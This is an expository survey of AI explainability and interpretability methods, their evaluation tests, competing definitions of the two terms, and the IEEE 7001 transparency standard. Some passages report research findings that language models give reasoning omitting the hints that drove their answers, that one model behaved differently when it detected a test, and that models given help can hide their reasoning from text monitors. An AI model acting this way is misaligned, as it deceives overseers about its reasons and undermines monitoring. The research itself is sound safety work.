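The applicant learns that each additional year lowers the estimated risk by 1.6 percentage points, which is true at age 25. At 65, the surrogate gives an impossible negative risk and also gets the direction wrong, since each additional year at that age raises the risk by 1.6 points. A wider neighbourhood would not help, because if the engineer weighted ages 25, 45 and 65 equally, the best-fitting line would be flat at about 0.21, and the explanation would be that age makes no difference.

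Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a linear explanation may fail even near the input if the black box is highly nonlinear there. Restricting an explanation to familiar terms can also make the right answer impossible to express. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. LIME can measure how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, so they suggest showing users this measurement.

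"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" tested LIME on a logistic regression and a decision tree trained to tell positive reviews of books and DVDs from negative ones. Both models were limited to at most ten words per review, so the exact words each one used were known. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 percent of these words on average. The test was fair but easy, since the models were simple and the score did not depend on whether LIME had given each word the right weight. The answer was also known in advance in the paper's better-known experiment, which used a classifier deliberately trained to identify wolves by the snow behind them.

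### Removing what the explanation marks

Researchers usually have no known correct explanation of a real black-box model to compare a proposed explanation with. Samek and colleagues point out that an expert could write a correct one only if they already understood how the network produces its output. Researchers therefore test whether the model behaves as the proposed explanation implies.

The usual test, called pixel-flipping or deletion, removes parts of an input one step at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. The researcher records the model's output after each step. If the output does depend most on the parts ranked highest, the score for the predicted class should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important parts first.

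Samek and colleagues ran the deletion test on two image networks, using three methods of making saliency maps. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. All three did far better than removing pixels at random.

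Integrated Gradients caused the steepest initial fall in scores. After the test had removed a tenth of the pixels from a picture of a Greater Swiss mountain dog, the network's score for that breed had mostly gone, although the picture looked almost intact. The map had highlighted the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not everything that made it recognise a dog. Integrated Gradients also produced the most cluttered maps. Samek and colleagues compared file sizes as a rough measure of readability, and for one network the maps took up about 5,800 bytes with Integrated Gradients, 1,800 with relevance propagation and 700 with occlusion.

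Removing features one at a time can also miss features the model relies on. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Here, income and savings each get half the credit. SHAP is a widely used method for estimating these values.

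The results of a deletion test also depend on how the researcher removes parts of the input. The network may never have seen a photograph with a black square in it, so its output may fall because the image is unfamiliar. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches from 116 test scans in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the lowest brightness in the image, or blocking them inside the network so that they played no part in its calculations. The scores below summarise the model's confidence as patches are removed, so lower is better.

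| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black paint, the best saliency method was barely better than a random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse, but with blocking all three methods were clearly better. A researcher who used only black paint might have concluded that none of the maps contained much information. Poolpol and colleagues prefer blocking because it removes a patch without creating an unnatural image.

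They also found that looking at the maps was a poor way to judge how faithful they were to the model. For a malignant case, all the methods tied to a particular diagnosis marked the region of the lesion, yet their scores differed considerably. The network was right about only 57 percent of the test scans, so the methods may rank differently on a more accurate network. The low accuracy does not undermine the method of testing, because a map can be faithful to an inaccurate model.

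Mumuni and Mumuni report similar instability across the field. Some saliency methods do well when the test removes the most important parts first but badly when it removes the least important first. Occlusion generally scores well, while Integrated Gradients often does not. Occlusion's scores may be weaker evidence in its favor than they seem, because the test alters the image in much the same way occlusion does to make its map.

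Removal tests can still give a clear result in a favourable case. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested explanations of forecasts for 30 series drawn at random from a panel of 174,685. Masking the periods that the explanation ranked highest worsened the forecast much faster than masking periods at random, and the difference was statistically significant in every repetition. This shows that the explanations contain real information about the model, although a random order is easy to beat.

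*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a proof that, without sufficient assumptions about the model, one cannot conclude from a large positive score given by the classic attribution methods that a feature is important to the prediction. It also cites an experiment in which researchers retrained a network specifically to make its saliency maps unreliable.

### Randomising the model

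Another way to test an explanation is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, until no learned weights remained. After each step they made a new saliency map and compared it with the original. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned, so it cannot help an engineer debug the network.

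In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels, matching them on more than 95 percent of the training images, but it could only guess on new images. Suppose doctors' diagnoses were shuffled among CT scans and a network was retrained on them. If the explanation for a scan stayed the same, it could not have been about the connection between scan and diagnosis.

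Maps from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed in both tests. Maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the output's sensitivity to the network's last layer of image features, also changed in both. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps, and those from its combination with Grad-CAM, barely changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

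Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the pixels that counted for and against the answer had swapped, and when the comparison took this into account, the similarity to the original map disappeared almost immediately. Someone who only looked at the pictures could have mistaken a map from a randomized network for a legitimate one.

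Adebayo and colleagues explained the appeal of such saliency maps by comparing them with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. An edge detector uses no trained network or training data, but its output closely resembles some saliency maps. The outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", and the viewer cannot tell that it came from the photograph alone.

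Later experiments supported part of this result but weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. This fits the failure of Guided Backpropagation, which modifies gradients.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with a removal test and got nearly opposite rankings of explanation methods. Guided Backpropagation did badly when they randomised the network, but it clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches.

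One problem with the test is that noisy maps score well. A method that returned a new random pattern every time would get an excellent score while explaining nothing, because it would never produce the same map twice. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

The other is that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after the change. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a randomised layer, so their outputs change less than expected.

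This second argument is harder to apply once every layer is random, because no trained part of the network is left for the map to reflect. In the 2018 experiments, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little even then. Arguably, failing the complete test counts seriously against using a method for debugging, while passing it proves very little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for researchers, recommends reporting at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

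Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which are tools for looking inside language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks up a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, although the random models had learned nothing, so a feature can have a neat description without being part of any computation the model has learned.

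*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested 116 such features by intervening on them directly. Changing a feature with a high SHAP score inside the model should have a large effect. The correlation between score and effect was about 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores did not reliably predict whether the effect would be positive or negative. An engineer could use the scores to list features worth checking, but would still have to check them.

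### When a language model states its own reasons

A language model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers. It produces this text as it produces any other, by predicting what comes next, and that process does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they justified wrong answers with plausible arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

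Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages don't show how current systems behave, but the test can be used on any model that writes out its reasoning.

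Planted hints are artificial, and researchers find much lower rates of unfaithful explanations when they look for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued for "yes" both times, or for "no" both times, and gave different facts in support. This happened in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model looks unreliable in the planted-hint experiment, but that experiment measures how often a model leaves out an influence on its answer, not how often it argues for answers that cannot both be true.

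Written reasoning that omits a hint the model used may still be accurate about the rest. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) tested models on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. The models could hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the text, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

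## How explainability is told apart from interpretability

When a language model gives sensible reasons for its answer but omits the hint that decided it, some researchers would call the model explainable. Others would call it interpretable but not explainable, and still others use the two words as synonyms. Much of this disagreement is only about words, but some is about what people can reasonably ask of a system.

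### Whether one implies the other

Gilpin and colleagues hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but not the reverse, because they require an explainable model to be complete as well as readable. They add completeness so that people can trust the model. In their view, people who rely on a black box need a readable description, but they also need the system to defend its actions, answer relevant questions and allow an audit.

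They describe an explanation as an answer to "why" questions that is complete when nobody can ask a further "why". A bank that tells an applicant "your income is too low" has given an understandable answer. But the applicant can still ask why a colleague with the same income got a loan, and the bank needs a more complete account of the model to reply.

Zhang and colleagues know that other researchers distinguish explainability from interpretability, but they choose not to. They see explanations as the core of interpretability. If a model is interpretable because it can provide explanations, "explainability" does not name a separate property.

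Another view is that every interpretable model is explainable, because a model whose workings are transparent can explain its outputs by default. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, lists this as one of three positions in the literature, alongside the two above, but describes it as treating interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, which is a different claim. A prerequisite would mean that no model can be explainable without being interpretable, which is what Gilpin and colleagues think. If interpretability is only sufficient, some models may be explainable without it, such as ResNet with a good saliency map. Anyone who accepts both claims has to apply the two words to exactly the same models.

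### Understanding a model or explaining a black box

Cynthia Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can understand it directly. She uses "explanation" for something engineers add to a black box because people cannot understand the black box itself. She bases her case against using black boxes for important decisions on this distinction.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the training of such a model as a search for the model f that minimises

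(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

The first part is the average error on the n training examples zᵢ. The penalty measures how hard the model is to read, and C sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up for readability. The engineer can also impose a strict limit, such as a maximum model size.

Suppose a bank compares two decision trees, and the penalty is C times the number of leaves, the end points where a tree makes its prediction. A tree with 12 leaves misclassifies 10 percent of past loans, and a tree with 5,000 leaves misclassifies 9 percent. If C is 0.0001, the small tree scores 0.10 + 0.0012 = 0.1012 and the large one 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59, so the bank chooses the small tree, which has the lower score. If C is 0.000001, the scores are about 0.100 and 0.095, and the bank chooses the large one. The two trees tie when C is about 0.000002. The formula does not determine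 the right value of C, and a model that minimises it may still be too hard to read for practical use.

The constraints vary by field. For tables of data, Rudin and colleagues usually want a model to use few features. They do not ask this of image models, since a classifier that looked at only a few pixels would hardly be easier to understand. They also treat interpretability as a matter of degree. A model is fully interpretable if people can understand all its calculations, and partially interpretable if they can understand only some of them, or only the predictions.

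A model is sometimes hard to distinguish from an explanation of it. A loan officer who follows one path through the 5,000-leaf tree gets a short account of one decision without understanding the whole tree. That account is accurate because it consists of the model's own steps. A surrogate fitted by LIME can be just as short and still be wrong, because it is a different model.

### Explanations for an audience

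Other researchers tie the difference to the people who receive an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to an observer. It describes explainability as an active characteristic that covers anything a model does to clarify its workings. A loan officer can understand a short decision tree printed on a card without further explanation, but an image network needs a procedure that produces an account of its answer.

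They adopt an earlier survey's view of an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker. The interface has to be both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. They add the audience in their own definition, under which an AI system is explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. They argue that the definition has to include the audience because both the choice of details and their clarity depend on who the audience is.

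This is a sensible reason, but the definitions do not fit together well. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also define interpretability as the ability to explain something in understandable terms, which sounds active. Their definition of explainable AI also leaves out the requirement of accuracy that came with the interface. A bank that clearly but falsely blames an applicant's income would satisfy that definition.

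Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 publications, quoted three inconsistent distinctions between explainability and interpretability, and proposed a fourth. In their version, explainability provides insights to a target audience to fulfil a need, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about the field. For example, a saliency map of a chest X-ray might help a radiologist check a diagnosis. The radiologist recognises the marked shadow, but the patient may see only a coloured patch, so the map is more interpretable to the radiologist.

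Saeed and Omlin's definition makes interpretability a property of the explanation instead of the model. Since they ask whether an explanation is consistent with the audience's knowledge, the definition also risks rewarding explanations for agreeing with what people already believe. For the classifier that identifies wolves by the snow behind them, a map that marked the wolf's head would be wrong, but it would fit a zoologist's knowledge better than one that marked the snow.

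Some evidence suggests that this risk is real. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, cites a 2023 study in which laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts in the field relied on how well the explanation matched their prior knowledge.

*Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) quotes a pair of definitions by Montavon, Samek and Müller. An interpretation translates an abstract concept into a domain that people can make sense of. An explanation is the collection of features from that domain that contributed to a particular decision. If researchers establish that a pattern of activity in an image network stands for stripes, they have interpreted that pattern. If they then show that stripes and hooves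 led the network to answer "zebra" for one photograph, they have explained that answer. The explanation depends on the interpretation, because without it the list of contributing features would contain only numbers.

Zhong treats interpreting and explaining as things people do. An analyst reads meaning into the data, the model or its output, then constructs an account for someone else, who has to interpret that account. Interpretability is how well an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from what they see, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account that is meant to make an outcome understandable. The recipient may still understand something other than what was meant, so finding out whether they have understood takes an experiment, much like the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend.

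### Swapping "how" and "why"

Several authors assign a question to each term to make the distinction easier to remember, but they disagree about which question goes with which term. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, pairs interpretability with "why?" and explainability with "how?". Ramachandram and colleagues do the reverse. Habiba and colleagues use a spatial image instead, and their distinction is close to Rogha's.

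| | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rogha | Why? The relation between inputs and outputs | How? The procedures inside the model |
| Habiba and colleagues | Looking at the model: how inputs cause outputs | Looking inside the model: its inner workings |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | How does the model function internally? | Why did it make this decision? |

Part of the confusion comes from how these authors combine earlier definitions. Rogha reports that Gilpin and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to "why" questions, but assigns "why" to interpretability. Habiba and colleagues list Gilpin's phrase about describing "the internals of a system" under interpretability, but their own distinction puts the internals under explainability.

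The questions "how" and "why" are also ambiguous. If an applicant asks how or why a short decision tree refused them, the bank can answer either question by showing the path through the tree. The answers differ for a large network, which computes its refusal through billions of multiplications but may have refused because of a missed payment. Gilpin and colleagues say that an account of a network's processing tells people why a particular input leads to a particular output, and they compare it to tracing the execution of a program. Many people would call that an account of how. It is clearer to say whether an account relates inputs to outputs or describes the processing between them.

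### Interpretability as knowledge of a network's internals

In research on large neural networks, "interpretability" increasingly refers to what happens between input and output. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at an IEEE conference in 2023, defines an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. It surveys over 300 works, focusing on "inner" methods, which study a network's internal structures and representations. These methods may examine single weights, single units, groups of connected units or the information that a whole layer carries, but they do not include saliency maps of the input.

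One inner method is to disable part of a network. If only one unit in an image classifier detects dogs, switching it off should make the classifier worse at recognising them. This tests whether the unit affects the output, whereas a list of pictures that activate the unit shows only that its activity correlates with dogs. Some units respond to several unrelated things, and Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of these units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

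The definition of mechanistic interpretability includes this kind of causal test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two criteria. The research must examine a network's internals, such as its units or learned parameters, and it must support causal claims by intervening on those internals.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out whether it contains some piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may never use it. The work becomes mechanistic when researchers alter the activity along the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes as expected.

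In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The narrow technical use requires identifying causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical use covers any study of its internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about the dangers of advanced AI, and the other to all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

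Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image networks, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together perform a task. In a well-known later example, a language model given the sequence ABABA can predict B with the help of induction heads, components that find an earlier A and work with other components that attend to whatever followed it. This is a mechanism in the narrow sense, but some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output, including how the model detects that the sequence repeats and how it turns the B it has found into a prediction.

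The boundary between mechanistic and other interpretability work has been hard to maintain. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Neel Nanda classed activation patching, a way of intervening on a network's internal activity, as mechanistic in his popular guide to the field. He attributed the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as not mechanistic. Mechanistic researchers have also returned to gradient-based attribution, although Olah introduced the term "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from such methods.

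The newer sense also fits poorly with Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which requires terms that a person can understand. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts that people have no words for. Researchers could perhaps locate such a concept and show what it causes without being able to say what it means. They would have found a mechanism, but Doshi-Velez and Kim would probably not call the result interpretable.

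Researchers also disagree about how fully they should try to understand models. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of future AI and measures its progress on test tasks with today's models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work with a version of Claude Sonnet that behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness so that they could observe how the model behaved without it. They did this without fully explaining how the awareness arose, because their purpose did not require it.

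Leo Gao argued for the opposite, more ambitious view in 2025, according to Barez and colleagues. On this view, researchers need a comprehensive account of a model's computations to rule out hidden failures, and they should show that the circuits they find are both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour they are explaining. Gao concedes that current tools fall far short of this, so by this standard nobody has yet made a large language model interpretable. Pragmatic researchers will use any method that helps, even one that ignores the model's internals, so they treat "interpretability" more as the name of a research field than as a property of a model.

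### Four systems under each definition

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same four systems. The first two are the loan trees from Rudin's formula. The small tree has 12 leaves and therefore 11 questions, and fits on a card. The large tree has 5,000 leaves and 4,999 questions, but if it is evenly balanced, any one decision takes at most 13 of them. The third system is an image network with saliency maps that pass the randomisation test, and the fourth is a language model that writes out its reasons.

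Few of these researchers discuss the same systems, so most verdicts are inferences from the wording of their definitions. "Both" means interpretable and explainable.

| Definition | 12-leaf tree | 5,000-leaf tree | Image network with saliency maps | Language model with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Both | Neither as a whole | Interpretable only | Interpretable only |
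| Zhang and colleagues | Both | Both | Both, once the viewer supplies the reason | Both |
| Rudin and colleagues | Interpretable, so needs no separate explanation | Not interpretable as a whole | Explained only | Explained only |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Both, if it displays its path | Explainable, one path at a time | Explainable only | Explainable only |
| Saeed and Omlin; Zhong | Both | Both, for one decision | Explainable; interpretable to some viewers | Explainable; interpretable to some readers |
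| Rogha; Habiba and colleagues | Both | Both, for one decision | Interpretable at most | Interpretable at most |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | Both | Explainable; hard to call interpretable | Explainable only | Explainable only |
| Barez and colleagues (mechanistic sense, extended to trees) | Interpretable by reading it | Interpretable part by part | Not from the maps alone | Not from the text alone |

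Only the 12-leaf tree is plainly interpretable in every row. The image network's map shows which parts of the picture mattered but not what the network did with them. Rogha gives the network the opposite label from Ramachandram and colleagues, but they could agree on all the facts about it, and the disagreement would disappear if one side swapped the words "interpretable" and "explainable".

Zhang and colleagues call the large tree interpretable despite its size, but Gilpin and colleagues do not. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who wants to look up a particular decision can use the tree as it is, while someone who has to approve the whole model before the bank starts using it would have to read all 4,999 questions.

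For the language model, the issue is accuracy. Its text may meet Saeed and Omlin's standard if readers find it sensible and useful, but it meets Gilpin and colleagues' standard only if it also lets readers anticipate what the model will do. The hint experiments showed that text can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

The language model also fits poorly into Rudin's division between a readable model and a separate explanation, because the same network produces both the reasons and the answer. The model needs the written steps for some questions but not for others, so which side of the division it falls on may change from one question to the next.

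The choice of word matters in a written requirement. Suppose a hospital's contract says that a diagnostic system must be "explainable". The supplier could meet Ramachandram and colleagues' definition by delivering saliency maps. Rogha's definition would require it to account for the network's internal procedures, and Gilpin and colleagues' definition would require it to show that the explanations let doctors anticipate the system's behaviour. These are very different amounts of work, and a doctor who expected to be able to anticipate the system's behaviour but received only saliency maps could rely on the system in cases where the maps give no warning of an error.

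### The case for and against one vocabulary

People who work with these methods are divided too. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 people from industry and universities about explaining systems that process language. They held the interviews between December 2023 and September 2024. They list ten participants from industry and five from universities, but give the split as nine and six when discussing the study's limits.

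Seven of the 15 said the two words are interchangeable. Ten associated explainability with a model's outputs and decisions, and ten associated interpretability with the model itself, including its internals. These associations match Ramachandram and colleagues and contradict Rogha. At least two of the seven must also have linked explainability to outputs, so some people who called the words interchangeable still had different associations with them.

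People in industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the researchers did. The sample is far too small to show how common each usage is, and Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from it, but it does show that the confusion extends beyond survey papers. The interviewees had less trouble saying what makes an explanation useful. They wanted it to reflect what the model does and be easy to understand, which is close to the two qualities Gilpin and colleagues ask for.

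Most of the interviewees thought common definitions were important. Dhaini and colleagues add that these would help newcomers and make the methods easier to adopt. Saeed and Omlin argue that without a satisfactory definition of interpretability, researchers cannot determine whether a new method explains models better than an old one. They also note that researchers use different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts. Of the 58 publications they reviewed, 23 called for more formal rigour, which includes agreed definitions.

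Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition of interpretability exists. They compare it to predictive performance, which engineers measure in different ways depending on the problem. They think listing every useful measure of interpretability would be as futile as listing every measure of performance. This is a good argument against imposing one measure on both loan decisions and medical images, but a weaker one against agreeing on what "interpretability" and "explainability" refer to. Engineers agree on roughly what "performance" means even though they measure it in many ways.

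New proposals have not yet settled how the two terms differ. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Saeed and Omlin, and Habiba and colleagues each found the terminology confused and proposed another distinction. In October 2026 Zhong still found no consensus and proposed one too. Dhaini and colleagues reported that their interviewees disagreed, and instead used "explainability" for both ideas in the rest of their paper.

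Habiba and colleagues make a more modest proposal that seems more likely to work. They suggest that a requirements engineer, who finds out what a system's users need and tells its developers, should agree on a vocabulary for each project with the users, the experts in the field and the machine-learning engineers. The same people would then decide who needs an explanation, of what, and how much is enough. A hospital and its supplier, for example, can do this before signing a contract, without waiting for researchers to agree on definitions.

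## Transparency as a requirement in engineering standards

A technical standard has to work for products that don't exist yet and for inspectors who know neither the designers nor the users, so its writers can't settle the meaning of "explainable" between themselves, as a hospital and its supplier can in a contract. A rule such as "the model must be interpretable" gives an inspector little to check, because whether someone can understand a model depends on who they are, and finding out may take an experiment. Standards writers have therefore often specified what information each person involved with the model should receive.

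### Information owed to people

The most detailed example is IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the drafters' approach in *IEEE P7001* (the P marks a standard still in preparation). The standard covers any system that can make decisions itself in response to input, whether or not it uses machine learning. Examples include care robots, driverless cars, chatbots and software that recommends loans.

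Earlier ethical guidelines used "transparency" to mean different things. British research funders asked that a robot's machine nature be transparent, meaning that nobody should mistake it for a living thing. A European Commission expert group used the word to cover traceability, explainability and communication. Winfield and colleagues doubt that any definition of an ethical value could be universally accepted, so the drafters wrote a definition of transparency for use within the standard. Under this definition, a system is transparent when it or its designers give a stakeholder honest information relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. The form and level of detail must be meaningful to that stakeholder.

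A bank fails this definition if it tells an applicant they were rejected because of their income when the reason was a missed payment, since that information is false. A printout of ResNet's parameters is accurate and relevant to the causes of the network's answers, but it also fails because the recipient can't understand it. The definition thus requires much the same two qualities as Gilpin and colleagues do, accuracy and readability, but applies them to a message instead of a model.

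The message can also come from the designers, for example through records of their decisions during development or an interactive manual. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses a similarly broad meaning of transparency. It distinguishes "assurance transparency", the visibility of human decisions throughout a system's life, from "machine transparency", the visibility of what goes on inside the system, including explanations of its output. In discussions of AI ethics, "transparency" often means only machine transparency.

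IEEE 7001 treats explainability as part of transparency and defines it as the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making processes. Most researchers use the term more broadly, to include explanations for experts. An engineer who runs LIME to find out why a classifier fails is using explainability in the researchers' sense, but under IEEE 7001 the engineer's access counts only as transparency. Winfield and colleagues call their definition workable and do not offer it for general use.

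### Five groups and six levels

The drafters then had to make transparency measurable. They admit that this looked impossible at first, since transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. But thresholds can be based on differences such as how easy a manual is to use, or how much an accident investigator can discover, from nothing to a detailed timeline.

The standard therefore has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable) for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level above 0 requires something specific to be present, and the assessor decides only whether it demonstrably is. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

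| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
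| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another, so a robot at level 4 also has everything in levels 2 and 3. A manufacturer may supply users with the simulation but not the printed manual, because the users' levels are not cumulative.

Level 1 is meant to describe what a well-designed product of 2021 already had or could easily add. The drafters considered setting all the levels so that most good products would score highly, but decided to challenge designers instead, and some of the upper levels called for techniques still in research. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article by the IEEE Standards Association, gives an example of the gap between existing products and the upper levels. Driverless cars carried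 simple recorders from which investigators could learn what had gone wrong but not why. Logs do not have to include reasons until level 4.

For the general public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine at the start of any interaction and to be hard to mistake for anything else. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since it may record bystanders. At the lowest level for safety certifiers, the manufacturer provides documents showing how it tested the system. At higher levels, certifiers may need the source code, everything required to repeat the tests and, if the system learns, details of where its training data came from. The scale for lawyers concerns the manufacturer more than the machine. Its lowest level requires certified quality management, and higher levels add an assessment of ethical risks, ethical governance processes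 and complete audit trails.

Designers can use the scales before they build anything. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company, nextVac, that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals and care homes. The company writes a specification that sets a level for each group, drafts a design, assesses its ethical risks and repeats the process until the product is feasible and acceptable. The specification also records why nextVac does not aim higher. For example, the cleaner needs no "why" function because it has only a few behaviours, and lights and sounds show which one is under way.

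A higher level of transparency is not always better. It can weaken security, and an explanation given to one person may reveal private facts about another. The standard sets no minimum for a given type of product, so designers have to judge from the risks how much transparency is enough.

### Scoring a robot bear

The scales can also be used to assess a finished product. Winfield and colleagues apply them to RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet connection to speech recognition and a chatbot. An earlier assessment of its ethical risks had found that a child might trip over the bear, become addicted to it or come to believe that it cared for them. It also found that the bear kept no log, so an accident would have been almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added a log.

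RoboTED reaches level 1 for users because parents get a manual that explains the risks and how to reduce them, guard against hacking and check that personal data has been deleted. An interactive online guide for parents and children raises it to level 2. Level 3 would require RoboTED to explain what it has just done.

RoboTED, a robot bear, meets level 1 for the general public by announcing that it is a robot when someone switches it on or it wakes from sleep. At level 2, nextVac's cleaner has to show where its sensors are, and the company has to publish what data it stores and why. RoboTED gets no credit for disclosures like these, although a visiting child might not guess that the bear's eyes are cameras.

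The bear gets level 2 for certifiers because they can see that it meets a European safety standard for electric toys and can read how the manufacturer validated it. It also gets level 2 for investigators because of the new log, without which it would presumably have scored 0. Most robots could not reach level 3 for investigators in 2021, because that level requires the log to follow an existing standard and there was none for robots in general. For lawyers, the bear gets level 2 because the manufacturer can show them the assessment of ethical risks.

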